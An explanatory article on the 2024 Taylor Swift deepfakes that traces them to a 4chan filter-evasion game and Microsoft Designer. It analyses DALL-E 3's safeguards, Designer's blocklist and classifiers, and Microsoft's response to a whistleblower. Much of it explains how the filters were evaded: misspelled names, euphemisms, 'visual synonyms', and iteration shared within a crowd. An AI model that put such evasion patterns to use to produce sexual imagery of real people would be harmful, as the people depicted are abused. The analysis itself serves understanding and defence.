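# The January 2024 Taylor Swift deepfakes and the failure of Microsoft Designer's filters

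## How the images were made, spread and traced

In late January 2024, sexually explicit fake pictures of the American singer Taylor Swift, made with artificial intelligence, spread across X, formerly Twitter. One post drew more than 45 million views before X removed it. Journalists and researchers traced the pictures to a group on the messaging app Telegram and a thread on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People there were using Microsoft Designer, a free product with filters meant to block such images.

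A text-to-image model is an AI model that makes a picture from a user's written description, called a prompt. Most such models learn from very large collections of captioned pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps, each bringing the picture closer to what the prompt describes. The noise differs from run to run, so the same prompt rarely gives the same picture twice.

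Microsoft Designer was a hosted service. A company that hosts an image model on its own servers can check each prompt before the model runs and each picture before the user sees it. Nobody can enforce such checks on an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it at home. Designer was free and still labeled a "preview" in January 2024, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*. VentureBeat's *Microsoft adds new restrictions to Designer AI* identifies the model behind its image generator as OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

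Non-consensual intimate imagery means sexual or nude pictures of a real person, whether authentic or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. Journalists usually call the synthetic kind deepfakes. Deepfakes of Swift existed before 2024, but by then they took less effort to make. Six years earlier, a fake of Swift required thousands of pictures of her face, powerful hardware and patience, according to 404 Media's *The Taylor Swift Deepfakes Disaster Threatens to Change the Internet*. By 2024, free online tools from large technology companies were enough. Easier tools also led to a wider range of victims. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of this material on 4chan, notes that earlier research found mostly female celebrities among the targets, and describes a spread to ordinary people.

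### From 4chan to X

The earliest firm date comes from Graphika, a company that analyses social networks and disinformation. Its researchers traced the first explicit AI image of Swift to a 6 January post in the 4chan thread, according to The New York Times' *Fake and Explicit Images of Taylor Swift Started on 4chan, Study Says* (2024). Images of her reportedly reached Telegram 11 days later, on 17 January, and X the day after. The Daily Mail, a British newspaper, reported that a website that collects sexualised pictures of celebrities had already posted Swift images on 15 January.

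The 6 January thread is the earliest appearance Graphika could date for the images that later spread more widely, but it was probably not the first place where anyone made such pictures. According to The A.V. Club's *Outraged fans fight back against Taylor Swift AI porn images*, Alex Kaplan, a researcher at the nonprofit Media Matters for America, said that AI-made pornographic images of Swift had been circulating on 4chan for months.

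If Graphika's dates are right, Swift images had been on X for nearly a week without much notice before a post by one verified account spread widely on Wednesday 24 January. The post stayed up for about 17 hours and drew over 45 million views, about 24,000 reposts, and hundreds of thousands of likes and bookmarks, according to The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024). By the time X suspended the account, other users had reposted the images, new fakes had appeared, and "Taylor Swift AI" was trending in some regions, which led more people to the fakes. X's rules banned both deceptive synthetic media and non-consensual nudity, but X failed to enforce them.

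Swift's fans reported accounts in bulk and flooded the relevant hashtags with ordinary concert footage, so that people searching for the fakes would find that instead. Meanwhile, the images spread to Facebook and other platforms. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, found at least a couple of dozen distinct AI-generated images, according to NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media*. More than one person may have made them.

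The view counts published by news outlets do not all measure the same thing. The Verge's 45 million is for one post. An AFP story in the Taipei Times (2024) gives 47 million for one image and mentions the same 17 hours, so it is probably a later reading of the same post. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* gives 27 million views and more than 260,000 likes in the 19 hours before the account that posted the images was suspended. The lowest figure, 22 million, comes from Thalen's *Explicit AI images of Taylor Swift got 22 million views* and is also for a single account.

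A post's view count only goes up, so a post with 45 million views after 17 hours cannot have 27 million after 19. The Verge and NBC must have looked at different posts or taken their readings at different moments. X counts a view when it displays a post to someone, so one person can account for several views. The counts also leave out copies posted by other accounts. The summary in *Significant Increase in Deepfake Nudes of Taylor Swift Circulating on Social Media*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms from AI systems, nevertheless gives 45 million as the figure for all the images together. The real total was higher, and nobody seems to know by how much.

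X then blocked searches for Swift's name. The searches produced an error message from about 27 January until the company restored them on Monday 29 January, as South China Morning Post's *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches* reported. Joe Benarroch, X's head of business operations, described the block as temporary and precautionary. Reporters at The Verge could still find the fakes by misspelling her name or putting it in quotation marks, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Taylor Swift deepfakes could be the tip of an AI-generated iceberg* (2024). Misspelling a celebrity's name was also one way people had got past Designer's filters. Newsday noted that the phrase "Taylor Swift AI" apparently stayed blocked after X restored searches for her name.

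### Following the images back

The source of the images was unknown on the first day. Ars Technica's *X can’t stop spread of explicit, fake AI Taylor Swift images* (2024) suggested that somebody had trained a model on photographs of Swift, probably with help from a website specialising in celebrity models. This was plausible, since people had been making such fakes that way for some time. NBC called the origin unclear but reported that the images carried a watermark pointing to a years-old website that publishes fake nudes of celebrities. This may be the site the Daily Mail referred to. The watermark was weak evidence of who made the images or with what tool, because a site can stamp its name on any picture it reposts.

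On 25 January, Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole of the technology news site 404 Media reported that the same images that had flooded X the night before had been posted a day earlier in a Telegram group devoted to abusive images of women. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* quotes the core of their report. After the images went viral, members of the group joked that the attention might get it shut down. The reporters also found that at least one of the tools the group used was a free Microsoft text-to-image generator.

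The match between the pictures is strong evidence that the images were in the Telegram group before they spread widely on X. It is weaker evidence about who made them, because members of a group like this trade pictures and someone could have copied these from another site. 404 Media widened its account the following week, reporting in *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift* that the images came "from 4chan and a Telegram channel".

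404 Media saw the viral images on Telegram on about 23 January, while the dates in The New York Times put Swift images there on the 17th. Both can be right if people posted the pictures to the group, or across Telegram, over several days and only some of them went viral.

Graphika's report, which reached the press in early February, described what members of a 4chan community were doing in the weeks before anyone outside paid attention. Users had held daily competitions for weeks to find words and phrases that would get sexual images of famous women past the filters of popular image generators, according to Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says*. The New York Times names the generators as OpenAI's DALL-E and Microsoft's Designer and Bing Image Creator. Users in the thread asked for "tips and tricks" and wished the players luck.

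According to The New York Times, people playing the game complimented each other's results and asked for the prompts behind them. This quickly spread any method that worked. One user complained that a prompt had produced a celebrity in a swimsuit rather than nude. The filters were evidently blocking some content, and players responded to each refusal by trying another wording. 4chan's sitewide rules did not specifically forbid explicit AI images of real adults.

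Cristina López G., a senior analyst at Graphika, thought the game explained the behaviour. She said in a statement that the community was "motivated by the 'challenge'" of getting round the safeguards and saw new restrictions as one more obstacle to defeat. Her view has some support, because the players could have made such images with less trouble. Columbia Journalism Review, drawing on 404 Media's reporting, pointed out that it was quite easy to download a model from Civitai, a site that hosts them, and make pornographic images of celebrities on a home computer. No filter would have interfered, so people who wanted only the pictures had little reason to spend weeks getting round Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules. At least some of those who did must have enjoyed the contest, or found the commercial tools more convenient or better at the job.

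According to Graphika, many actresses, singers and politicians appeared in the thread more often than Swift did. Despite the publicity, users were still asking for Swift deepfakes, at least one of them violent, on 30 January, a day after X had restored its search, Bloomberg reported. Two years later, in *Abusing Athletes*, López G. found 4chan users making such images of athletes at the 2026 Winter Olympics. She wrote that most users on these boards usually ask for a picture of a particular woman, and the more technically skilled ones supply it.

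Graphika's finding is probabilistic, and news outlets reported it that way. The New York Times wrote that the images "probably originated" in the challenge, while CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* used "likely". The thread points to a time, a motive and three possible tools, but the published evidence does not tie any particular viral picture to one of those tools.

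### Whether Designer made the viral images

Much of the coverage overlooked that gap. Platformer stated that Designer had created the images. Columbia Journalism Review attributed the same claim to 404 Media, whose first report had said only that "at least one tool" the group used was Designer. 404 Media's follow-up makes the stronger claim in its headline, but its text says only that people in the channel "were using Designer" to make images of celebrities. The AI Incident Database lists Microsoft Designer only as an alleged source. A Fortune newsletter reproduced in the database said there was "good evidence" for the claim, which seems about right.

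There is good but circumstantial evidence that the images were made with Designer. The viral images were in a Telegram group whose members used Designer, and the 4chan game where Graphika believes the images began also targeted it. Designer could also be made to produce this kind of picture. Thurrott reports that misspelled names and prompts without explicit sexual language had got round its safeguards, and that 404 Media found these methods no longer worked after Microsoft made changes. However, a group with several tools could have used a different one for these pictures, and the 4chan game also targeted Bing Image Creator and DALL-E.

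Microsoft did not confirm the link in the weeks that followed. It first told 404 Media that it was investigating, then said that it could not reproduce the explicit images with its tools, that its filters for explicit content "were running", and that it had found no evidence so far that anyone had bypassed them, according to Thurrott. DT Next's *Microsoft introduces more protections to AI tool that created Taylor Swift deepfakes* adds that the company could not confirm whether the images on X came from Designer. Microsoft was "continuing to investigate" in early February, The New York Times reported.

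This falls short of a denial and does little to clear Designer. A tester without the original prompt is unlikely to recreate a given picture, and even with the prompt, the model would produce something different on each run. The test may also have come too late. Platformer reported that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords within hours of the news taking off, so any later attempt would have met filters that the original users had not. Microsoft may have found no signs of a bypass because a prompt with no sexual words would not trigger a filter that looks for them, and would look like an ordinary request. The best evidence would be a record of which account entered which prompt and received which picture, and Microsoft was the most likely to have one.

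OpenAI told The New York Times that the explicit images did not come from its tools. CBS News reported a narrower denial, which covered ChatGPT and OpenAI's application programming interface, the channel through which other companies' software can call its models. OpenAI also said that it had worked to filter the most explicit material out of DALL-E's training data, and that products such as ChatGPT refused requests that asked for a public figure by name.

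OpenAI's denial covered the products it ran itself, ChatGPT and its programming interface. Designer used an OpenAI model, but Microsoft operated it as a separate service with its own checks on what users asked for. The denial could therefore be true even if DALL-E 3 had generated every one of the pictures inside Designer.

Designer is therefore the most likely source of at least some of the viral images, though the evidence would not satisfy a court. The evidence that it produced all of them is weaker. Reality Defender counted a couple of dozen distinct images, and new ones kept appearing after the first post went viral. By then, anyone with a home computer and an open-weight model could have been making more.

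## Which filters Designer had and why the prompts got through

If Designer made some of the viral pictures, they got past every check Microsoft had put around the model. Microsoft has published little about those checks. The fullest public account of the safeguards around DALL-E 3 is OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a technical document from 3 October 2023 about the model's release in ChatGPT. It describes the safeguards OpenAI thought necessary and how well they worked in tests, but Microsoft may not have adopted any of them.

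### OpenAI's safeguards for DALL-E 3

OpenAI first removed the most explicit sexual and violent pictures from the training data, since a model that has seen few such pictures should be worse at making them. The filters for DALL-E 2, the previous version, had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women and biased the model against drawing women, so OpenAI used narrower filters for DALL-E 3, aimed at categories such as graphic sexual content. An early version of DALL-E 3 could still produce what OpenAI called racy content, meaning pictures that might contain nudity or sex.

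In ChatGPT, GPT-4 read the user's message and wrote the prompt that DALL-E 3 received. It could refuse the request or rewrite it to fit OpenAI's rules, for example by replacing a named basketball star with "a professional basketball player". The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* describes this as a kind of stealth moderation. A language model used this way should also recognize many misspelled names, because its training text was full of spelling mistakes.

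OpenAI also ran two kinds of check on the text. One was a blocklist, which refuses any prompt containing a listed word or name. The other was a prompt classifier, a model that assesses whether the whole prompt breaks the rules, so it can refuse a prompt that contains no forbidden word. After the image model had made a picture, an output classifier checked the picture itself, regardless of what the user had typed, and could withhold it.

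To train its output classifier for sexual images, OpenAI first labelled pictures by their prompts, counting any picture from an unsafe prompt as unsafe. Many of these labels were wrong because unsafe prompts often yield harmless pictures, and OpenAI corrected them with the help of a Microsoft image-analysis tool. Early versions of the classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was sexual, so OpenAI pasted sexual images into harmless ones, covering a fifth of the area, and trained the classifier on the results.

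The share of racy images that the classifier caught rose from 73.5% to 93.9% on pictures from an early trial with users. On a set of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area, the number it caught rose from one to 50. The share of harmless images that it wrongly flagged, on a separate test set, fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. Despite these large improvements, the best version still missed about one in sixteen of the racy trial pictures and 14 of the 64 difficult ones.

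When a classifier flagged a picture, OpenAI's system could run the prompt again instead of refusing it, while steering the model away from whatever had set off the classifier. With this in place, 0.7% of a set of harmless-looking prompts, chosen because they tended to go wrong, still led to racy or borderline pictures.

### The tests on public figures

In its early (alpha) trial, OpenAI gave a small number of users access through ChatGPT and Discord, a chat platform. It analysed more than 100,000 requests and found about 3,500 images of public figures, which it put at less than 2.6%. The percentage seems to be of images, not requests, since 3,500 is 2.6% of roughly 135,000.

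Some of those public figures appeared even though the prompt did not name them. A request for "a famous pop-star" was sometimes enough. Outside testers also got recognisable public figures by using words that hinted at who the person was. A list of names cannot catch such prompts, so besides extending its list, OpenAI added refusals by ChatGPT and a classifier that looked for public figures in finished pictures.

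OpenAI then tested the result on 500 prompts that GPT-4 had written to ask for pictures of public figures. A classifier picked out the images that contained faces, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images identified the people, and human reviewers checked the identifications. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

The 2.5% looks low for a model that, by OpenAI's account, could "reliably" draw public figures. Some safeguards were probably already running during the test. Zero successes in 500 prompts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, if the prompts were a random sample of such requests with one picture each. The synthetic prompts were also easier to catch because they asked for public figures more explicitly than real users tended to.

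A further test used 500 real prompts from the alpha trial that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced images without one. This test is more informative for Designer because ChatGPT accounted for more than half of the refusals. A product without ChatGPT in front of the model would not have had those refusals, although the image component might have blocked some of the same requests.

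### What is public about Designer's filters

An OpenAI spokesperson said in October 2023 that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3", according to Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), an investigation of how 4chan users were making racist pictures with Microsoft's tools. OpenAI made the same distinction in a later statement to GeekWire, a technology news site. It said the model's training data had been filtered, but described the name refusals and the filtering of every finished image as safeguards in OpenAI's own products.

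Because Designer ran on the same model, the filtering of the training data is the one documented safeguard it must have had. According to the same statement, image classifiers also steer the underlying model away from harmful pictures. It is unclear whether this steering worked the same way in Microsoft's service.

Much of the evidence about Microsoft's own checks comes from Bing Image Creator, the image tool in its search engine. Microsoft (2024) called Designer "the former Bing Image Creator" in a February 2024 description of Copilot in Bing, its search assistant. The two products probably shared much of their filtering, though Microsoft did not confirm that every check was the same.

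The evidence for a blocklist is strong. 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported that in September 2023 Bing Image Creator refused any prompt containing "Julius Caesar", including one about him petting a cat, but accepted "Caesar" alone. A filter that assessed the meaning of the request would probably not treat the two so differently. Bellingcat also concluded from its own experiments that the tool relied on a predefined list of keywords. The tool refused the names of some Nazi concentration camps but often accepted those of others.

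Designer probably had a prompt classifier as well. Microsoft said it used AI-based classifiers on the text of prompts in Copilot in Bing, though it did not explain how they applied to images. Some refusals are also hard to explain with a blocklist. Bing Image Creator refused a request for a cat with a cowboy hat and boots, according to Windows Central's *Bing Image Creator's biggest flaw may soon be fixed by Microsoft*, and none of those words seems likely to have been blocked.

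No public document shows that Designer rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures, as ChatGPT did. Microsoft's FAQ from Designer's preview period mentions that the product used DALL-E 3 and the language model GPT-3.5, but it does not describe any filters. Copilot in Bing could add detail to a vague prompt, which is different from removing a name.

Bing Image Creator had an output check by October 2023. Bellingcat's researchers sometimes saw the message "Unsafe image content detected" after the tool had accepted a prompt and started generating the picture. Microsoft's undated help page *What is Image Creator?* mentions only prompt blocking. Its *Frequently asked questions* (2024), dated 13 May, several months after the Swift pictures, adds that the system also withholds harmful images from the set it delivers.

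Microsoft has published one measurement of how well Designer's filters worked, and it covers misleading political images. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), NewsGuard, an organisation that rates news sources, tried to get Designer to illustrate prominent false stories. Of 275 images, 12% contained problematic content. After Microsoft improved the filters and ran the prompts again, the figure fell to 3.6%. Microsoft already knew these prompts, so the filters may have improved less for others. The report gives no comparable figure for sexual images.

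### How wording defeats a word check

A blocklist checks a prompt for specific sequences of characters. DALL-E 3 responds to the prompt's meaning, because it learned from captioned pictures which descriptions go with which images. A prompt that avoids the listed words will therefore get through, and DALL-E 3 can still produce the image if it learned what the substitute wording describes.

Suppose a service tries to prevent pictures of the Eiffel Tower by putting the name on its blocklist. A user who types "Eifel Tower" can still get the picture, because the misspelling isn't on the list but is close enough for the model to draw the same building. A user can also get it by asking for the famous iron lattice tower in Paris, without using the name. The service can add "Eifel Tower" to its list, but there are 275 ways to replace one of the name's eleven letters with another, and unlimited ways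 to describe the tower.

A similar workaround succeeded with Bing Image Creator in late 2023, when Microsoft briefly blocked the word "Disney". A reporter described the studio without naming it and got a slightly blurry Disney logo, according to 404 Media's *Bing Generates Disney Logos, Definitely Won’t Incur Disney’s Wrath*. A few minutes later, the tool accepted the name again.

People reportedly evaded Designer's filters in three ways, which defeat different checks. One is altered spelling, which defeats a list of names. Neowin's *Microsoft patched the Designer AI loophole* describes a test by 404 Media in which Designer refused to draw a well-known actress by name but produced suggestive pictures of her when the reporters changed how they wrote her name. This is good evidence that Designer checked names by comparing strings. It also suggests that Designer either did not check finished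 pictures for famous faces or did so badly.

A euphemism, an innocent word used in place of a forbidden one, gets past a filter that blocks a list of sexual terms. A prompt classifier is more likely to catch it, because the surrounding words often show what it means. The classifier can still miss a euphemism that is unlike anything in its training data.

A prompt is harder to stop when it describes what should be visible without using sexual terms. It can get past a prompt classifier as well as a blocklist, because every part may be innocent and the whole may read like an ordinary scene. The output classifier is then the only remaining check.

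OpenAI knew about this problem before Microsoft's users exploited it. It called an innocent word or phrase that produces the same picture as a forbidden one a "visual synonym", such as "red liquid" for "blood". Testers found that early versions of DALL-E 3 were vulnerable to visual synonyms, which OpenAI wrote "point to a weakness of input classifiers" and show the need for several layers of protection. The previous model had the same weakness. In *DALL·E 2*, the newsletter year2049 summarizes OpenAI's warnings about that model and gives the example that it would draw a man with ketchup all over his shirt but refused the same request with blood.

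### The cost of a longer list

A company can respond to each evasion by adding to its blocklist, but every addition also blocks some innocent requests. In the invented example, a rule against prompts containing both "tower" and "Paris" would catch many descriptions of the Eiffel Tower, but it would also block requests for the Montparnasse Tower or a water tower in Paris, Texas.

Abusive requests are probably a small minority, so even a low error rate can affect many people. If, hypothetically, one request in 10,000 were abusive and a filter wrongly refused 1% of the innocent ones, it would refuse about 100 innocent requests for every abusive one it received.

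Users were already complaining in the autumn of 2023 that Microsoft's filters blocked harmless prompts. Windows Central reported that Bing Image Creator sometimes refused prompts that its own "random" button had produced. The tool displayed a warning that "even safe content can be blocked by mistake", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts*. When 404 Media asked about the Roman names, Microsoft said it was taking "a measured approach" and would adjust the filters as it received feedback. In October Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, said the company was improving the moderation system.

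Microsoft was therefore under some pressure to refuse fewer prompts about three months before the Swift pictures spread. It is not known whether Microsoft loosened any filter that mattered in January. By March 2024 the tool was refusing more prompts, including phrases as ordinary as "pro choice" and "pro life", which Stuff (2024) confirmed by trying them.

### Many people trying together

A filter that stops almost every attempt can still fail against a crowd. Assume that 1% of attempts to get a forbidden picture succeed, and that attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. These figures are also invented. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The chance of at least one success is

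1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95,

or about 95%. A hundred people making three attempts each would be enough. If the filter were ten times better and let through only 0.1% of attempts, the chance of a success in 300 attempts would fall to about 26%, but 3,000 attempts would bring it back to 95%. One success can do a great deal of harm, because people can copy the picture without going near the filter again.

Real attempts are not independent, because a blocklist that refuses a prompt once will refuse it every time. Submitting that prompt 300 times produces no images. Suspensions also reduce the number of attempts. Microsoft's *Designer for Web Image Generator and Brand Kit Terms Preview* (2023) provided for suspending users after repeated violations, although anyone could open another account for free.

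Cooperation has the opposite effect, because people learn from refusals and share whatever succeeds, as the 4chan players did. Once someone finds a wording that works, the next person to use it has a far better chance than 1%. So the simple formula may overstate how quickly a clumsy group first succeeds, and it understates how many pictures follow.

Independence is a better assumption for the output check, because a prompt that has passed the text checks produces a new picture to classify on every run. Image Creator also returned several images per prompt, so the classifier had several chances to make a mistake.

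### Why the output check did not stop the pictures

Misspelled names and indirect descriptions could get a request past the text checks, but they do not explain why an output classifier, which does not use the wording, would let a sexually explicit picture through. If Designer did make the viral pictures, there are several possible reasons, and the public record does not show which is right.

Designer may not have had the same output check as Bing Image Creator, or Microsoft may have set the check to withhold only the clearest cases. A stricter setting blocks more harmless images. In one test, OpenAI's classifier flagged about a tenth of the harmless images. Microsoft has not published the threshold it used in January 2024.

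The classifier may also have worked about as well as could be expected and still missed some pictures. OpenAI's version missed 6.1% of the racy images from its alpha trial. Microsoft's may have been better or worse, and people trying to beat a filter tend to find the kinds of picture it handles badly.

Another possibility is that Designer did not check whether a picture was both sexual and of a real person, the combination that made these pictures abusive. A nudity classifier may pass a suggestive picture that would be acceptable if it showed an invented person, and recognizing that it shows a real one takes a separate check. OpenAI had built such a check for its own products. There is no public evidence that Designer had one, and 404 Media's test with the actress suggests that it did not have one that worked. A missing check would explain the suggestive pictures better than the fully explicit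 ones, which a nudity classifier should have caught whoever they showed.

Microsoft probably had the records to find out why the prompts got through, because it told Designer's users that it collected their prompts and the product's responses. In its statement to 404 Media, it mentioned only "content filtering, operational monitoring and abuse detection" and did not say how these worked or whether one of them had failed.

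## What Microsoft changed and the dispute over earlier warnings

Platformer reported that Microsoft blocked the relevant keywords in Designer within hours of the news spreading widely, which would put the first change at about 25 January 2024. Microsoft did not publish the keywords.

On Friday 26 January, a spokesperson told 404 Media by email that Microsoft was investigating and "taking appropriate action". The rest of the email mostly restated existing policy, which was that the code of conduct banned adult and non-consensual intimate content and that people who kept trying to make it could lose access. The email mentioned no specific change to Designer. Around the same time, Microsoft told GeekWire that the origin of the images was unclear but that it had already strengthened its safety systems out of "extreme caution".

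Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke to NBC the same day, and NBC released part of the interview before broadcasting it on 30 January. Nadella called the fakes "alarming and terrible" and said "we have to act". He accepted that Microsoft was responsible for putting guardrails around the technology, and said that law enforcement and technology platforms could achieve more together than people assumed. GeekWire could not tell whether he was talking about Microsoft's role in the Swift case or about deepfakes in general. The released excerpt did not mention Designer.

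404 Media reported on Monday 29 January that Microsoft had added protections to Designer. The methods the outlet had described, altering names and leaving sexual terms out of prompts, had stopped working.

### What Microsoft disclosed about the fix

Microsoft's most specific statement appears in Thurrott's report. The company said its "content safety filters for explicit content were running" and that it had found "no evidence that they were bypassed so far". It also said that, as a precaution, it had moved to strengthen its "text filtering prompts", presumably meaning the filtering of text prompts, and to deal with misuse of its services.

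Microsoft disclosed that it had changed the checks on what users typed. It did not say whether it had added names to a blocklist, retrained a prompt classifier or done both, or whether it had also made the output classifier stricter. It also did not say how many harmful requests still got through, how many harmless ones Designer now blocked, or how many accounts it had suspended.

Users' complaints suggest how the fix may have worked. B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes one who called the tool "toast" because requests for several famous women now produced generic women of similar looks and ethnicity. Designer would have refused those prompts if it had used a blocklist. It may instead have been removing or replacing the names before the model saw them, as ChatGPT did for DALL-E 3, or steering the model away from famous faces. Microsoft's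 later paper *Addressing AI and Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse Risks* lists "prompt transformation" among the safeguards for image generation, but complaints on a message board are weak evidence that Designer had it in January 2024.

These users' complaints are better evidence that the fix had some effect, since they wanted the tool to work. 404 Media's retest also suggests that it did, but the retest covered only methods that Microsoft could have read about in 404 Media. According to Neowin, some 4chan users said they had already found other ways past the restrictions on Bing and Designer, though they may have been boasting. The Telegram channels stayed open, and their members were looking for weaknesses in other companies' generators.

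### Whether anyone "bypassed" the filters

Microsoft's statement seems to contradict 404 Media's report that people were getting around Designer's protections. 404 Media's reporters had also done so themselves in a test involving a well-known actress. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted that no other outlet had confirmed the claim about the Telegram group, but the reporters' test does not depend on that claim.

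Both accounts could be true if Microsoft was using "bypassed" in a narrow, technical sense, to mean that a request reached the model without going through the filter. The filter still runs on a prompt with a misspelled name, so an engineer checking the system would find it working, even though a reporter who saw the resulting picture would say that somebody had got past it.

Microsoft's statement also covered only its filters for explicit content. 404 Media's test got past a check on names and produced pictures that were suggestive, not explicit. Microsoft could therefore have known about the test and still truthfully said it had no evidence that the explicit-content filters had failed.

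This is probably the better explanation, because Microsoft usually uses the word more broadly. In its paper on child exploitation, Microsoft mentions prompts that have "somehow bypassed input filtering" and says other classifiers then check the output. In 2025 it also used "bypassing" to describe users rewording prompts that its filters had refused.

Neither explanation accounts for the fully explicit pictures. If Designer made them, its filters for explicit content failed to block them, however Microsoft described the failure. After the fix, Microsoft told VentureBeat that it was still investigating, and it does not seem to have published its findings.

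### Protection for people who are not famous

Neil Turkewitz, a former executive vice president of the Recording Industry Association of America, thought the changes did not go far enough. According to VentureBeat, he believed that Microsoft had designed them to stop deepfakes of celebrities and that they might still allow deepfakes of less famous people. The article includes no reply from Microsoft.

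He was right about any filter that works from a list of names, since somebody has to decide who goes on it. But a text-to-image model can draw a recognisable person from a name only if it learned that person's face in training. It did not learn most private people's faces, so a prompt with their name would produce a stranger. The people most exposed in Designer were probably minor actresses, online personalities and others who were famous enough for the model to have learned their faces but not famous enough to be on Microsoft's list. A check for sexual content would protect them too, because it works the same way whoever is in the picture. Microsoft said too little about its changes for anyone to tell how much they relied on names.

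Private people face a greater danger from tools that work from a photograph, and a change to Designer's text filters could not affect those tools. Former legal fellows of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which fights image-based sexual abuse, wrote in Tech Policy Press that they had seen deepfakes harm women well before the Swift case. Even after the fix, 404 Media's reporters expected sexual fakes of both celebrities and private people to continue until "something far worse happens".

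### Shane Jones's warnings

The day after 404 Media reported the fix, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, said publicly that he had warned the company about DALL-E 3 two months earlier. Jones did not work on the image generator but had tested it in his spare time, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024).

Most of the chronology comes from a letter and comments by Jones that GeekWire published. He said he had found a vulnerability that let users bypass DALL-E 3's guardrails and make violent and explicit images. He reported it to his managers on 1 December 2023, and they told him to file it in Microsoft's internal security-incident system as well. The security team replied the same day that it watched for threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, and that the problem he reported did not seem to affect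 either. It referred him to OpenAI's website and closed the case.

Jones sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December and heard nothing. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, urging OpenAI's nonprofit board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He told his managers about the post. His manager soon passed on a demand from Microsoft's legal department that he delete it immediately, with an explanation to follow. Jones deleted it. He wrote that he asked for the explanation repeatedly over the next month and never got one.

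On 30 January 2024 he wrote to Washington state's attorney general, its two US senators and one of its US representatives. He called the Swift images "an example of the type of abuse I was concerned about" and said that Microsoft had known about the vulnerabilities. He also asked the government to set up a system for employees of AI companies to report risks without fear of retaliation.

Microsoft replied that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI said the same about its own safety systems. Microsoft also said it had recommended that Jones use its internal reporting channels, so that it could test his concerns before he went public. Jones answered that he had used them on 1 December, and he quoted the message closing his case. Microsoft later updated its statement to say that the report concerned an OpenAI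 product and that a senior product leader had passed it to OpenAI.

Jones has the stronger case on procedure. A team responsible for network security looked at a report about harmful pictures, decided it was not a network-security problem and closed it within the day. Microsoft may have examined the technique properly later, but its first response gave Jones little reason to trust the internal process.

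It is much harder to say who was right about the technique. The news reports sensibly do not describe it, so outsiders cannot test it. Neither company said when it ran its tests. The technique could have worked on 1 December and failed by the time anyone tried it, or Jones could have been mistaken about what he had found. OpenAI said it investigated "immediately" on receiving the report, but it may have meant the copy from Microsoft rather than the one Jones submitted through the website.

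No public evidence shows that the Telegram group used Jones's technique, and he claimed in his letter only that the Swift images were the same type of abuse. Users could find the methods 404 Media described by trial and error, without a special vulnerability. Jones's case is therefore better evidence of how Microsoft handled warnings than of how anyone made the Swift images.

The artist Josh McDuffie also complained about Microsoft's generator. The Decoder reports that in late December 2023 he showed that certain prompts could make it depict mutilated heads of well-known politicians. He said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without an answer. His warning was in one way closer to the Swift case than Jones's, because it concerned violating pictures of recognisable people and clearly involved the wording of prompts.

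### The March letters and the newly blocked terms

Jones said on the evening of 30 January that Microsoft had still not contacted him to discuss his concerns. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reports that Microsoft claimed to have arranged meetings between him and its responsible-AI staff. These meetings may have taken place after his statement. By early March, according to The Decoder, he had been in touch with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI and had spoken to senior managers of the image generator, but had not received an answer that satisfied him.

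On 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency. He urged Microsoft to withdraw the image generator, now called Copilot Designer, until it was safer. He also wanted a higher age rating for the Android app and an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents. The FTC confirmed receiving the letter but declined to comment further. Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and again pointed to its internal channels.

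In these letters, Jones's main worry was now that the tool added harmful content that users had not asked for, which was a different problem from the one on Telegram. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) gives Jones's example of a request for a car accident, which sometimes produced a picture that included a sexually objectified woman. A stricter check on prompts would not help much here unless it refused all requests for car accidents.

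Jones told O'Brien that the core problem was in DALL-E 3, but that people using it through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful pictures because OpenAI's safeguards were different. OpenAI's own tests partly support him, since ChatGPT itself refused many of the prompts. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without waiting for a better model.

By 8 March, two days after the letters, Microsoft had blocked more terms. "Pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, now produced a warning that the prompt might conflict with the content policy and that repeated violations could lead to automatic suspension. Microsoft also blocked requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. GZERO Media presented the blocks as a response to Jones. In a statement to the broadcaster CNBC, Microsoft said only that it was continuously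 monitoring its filters and adding controls, but the timing makes a link to Jones likely.

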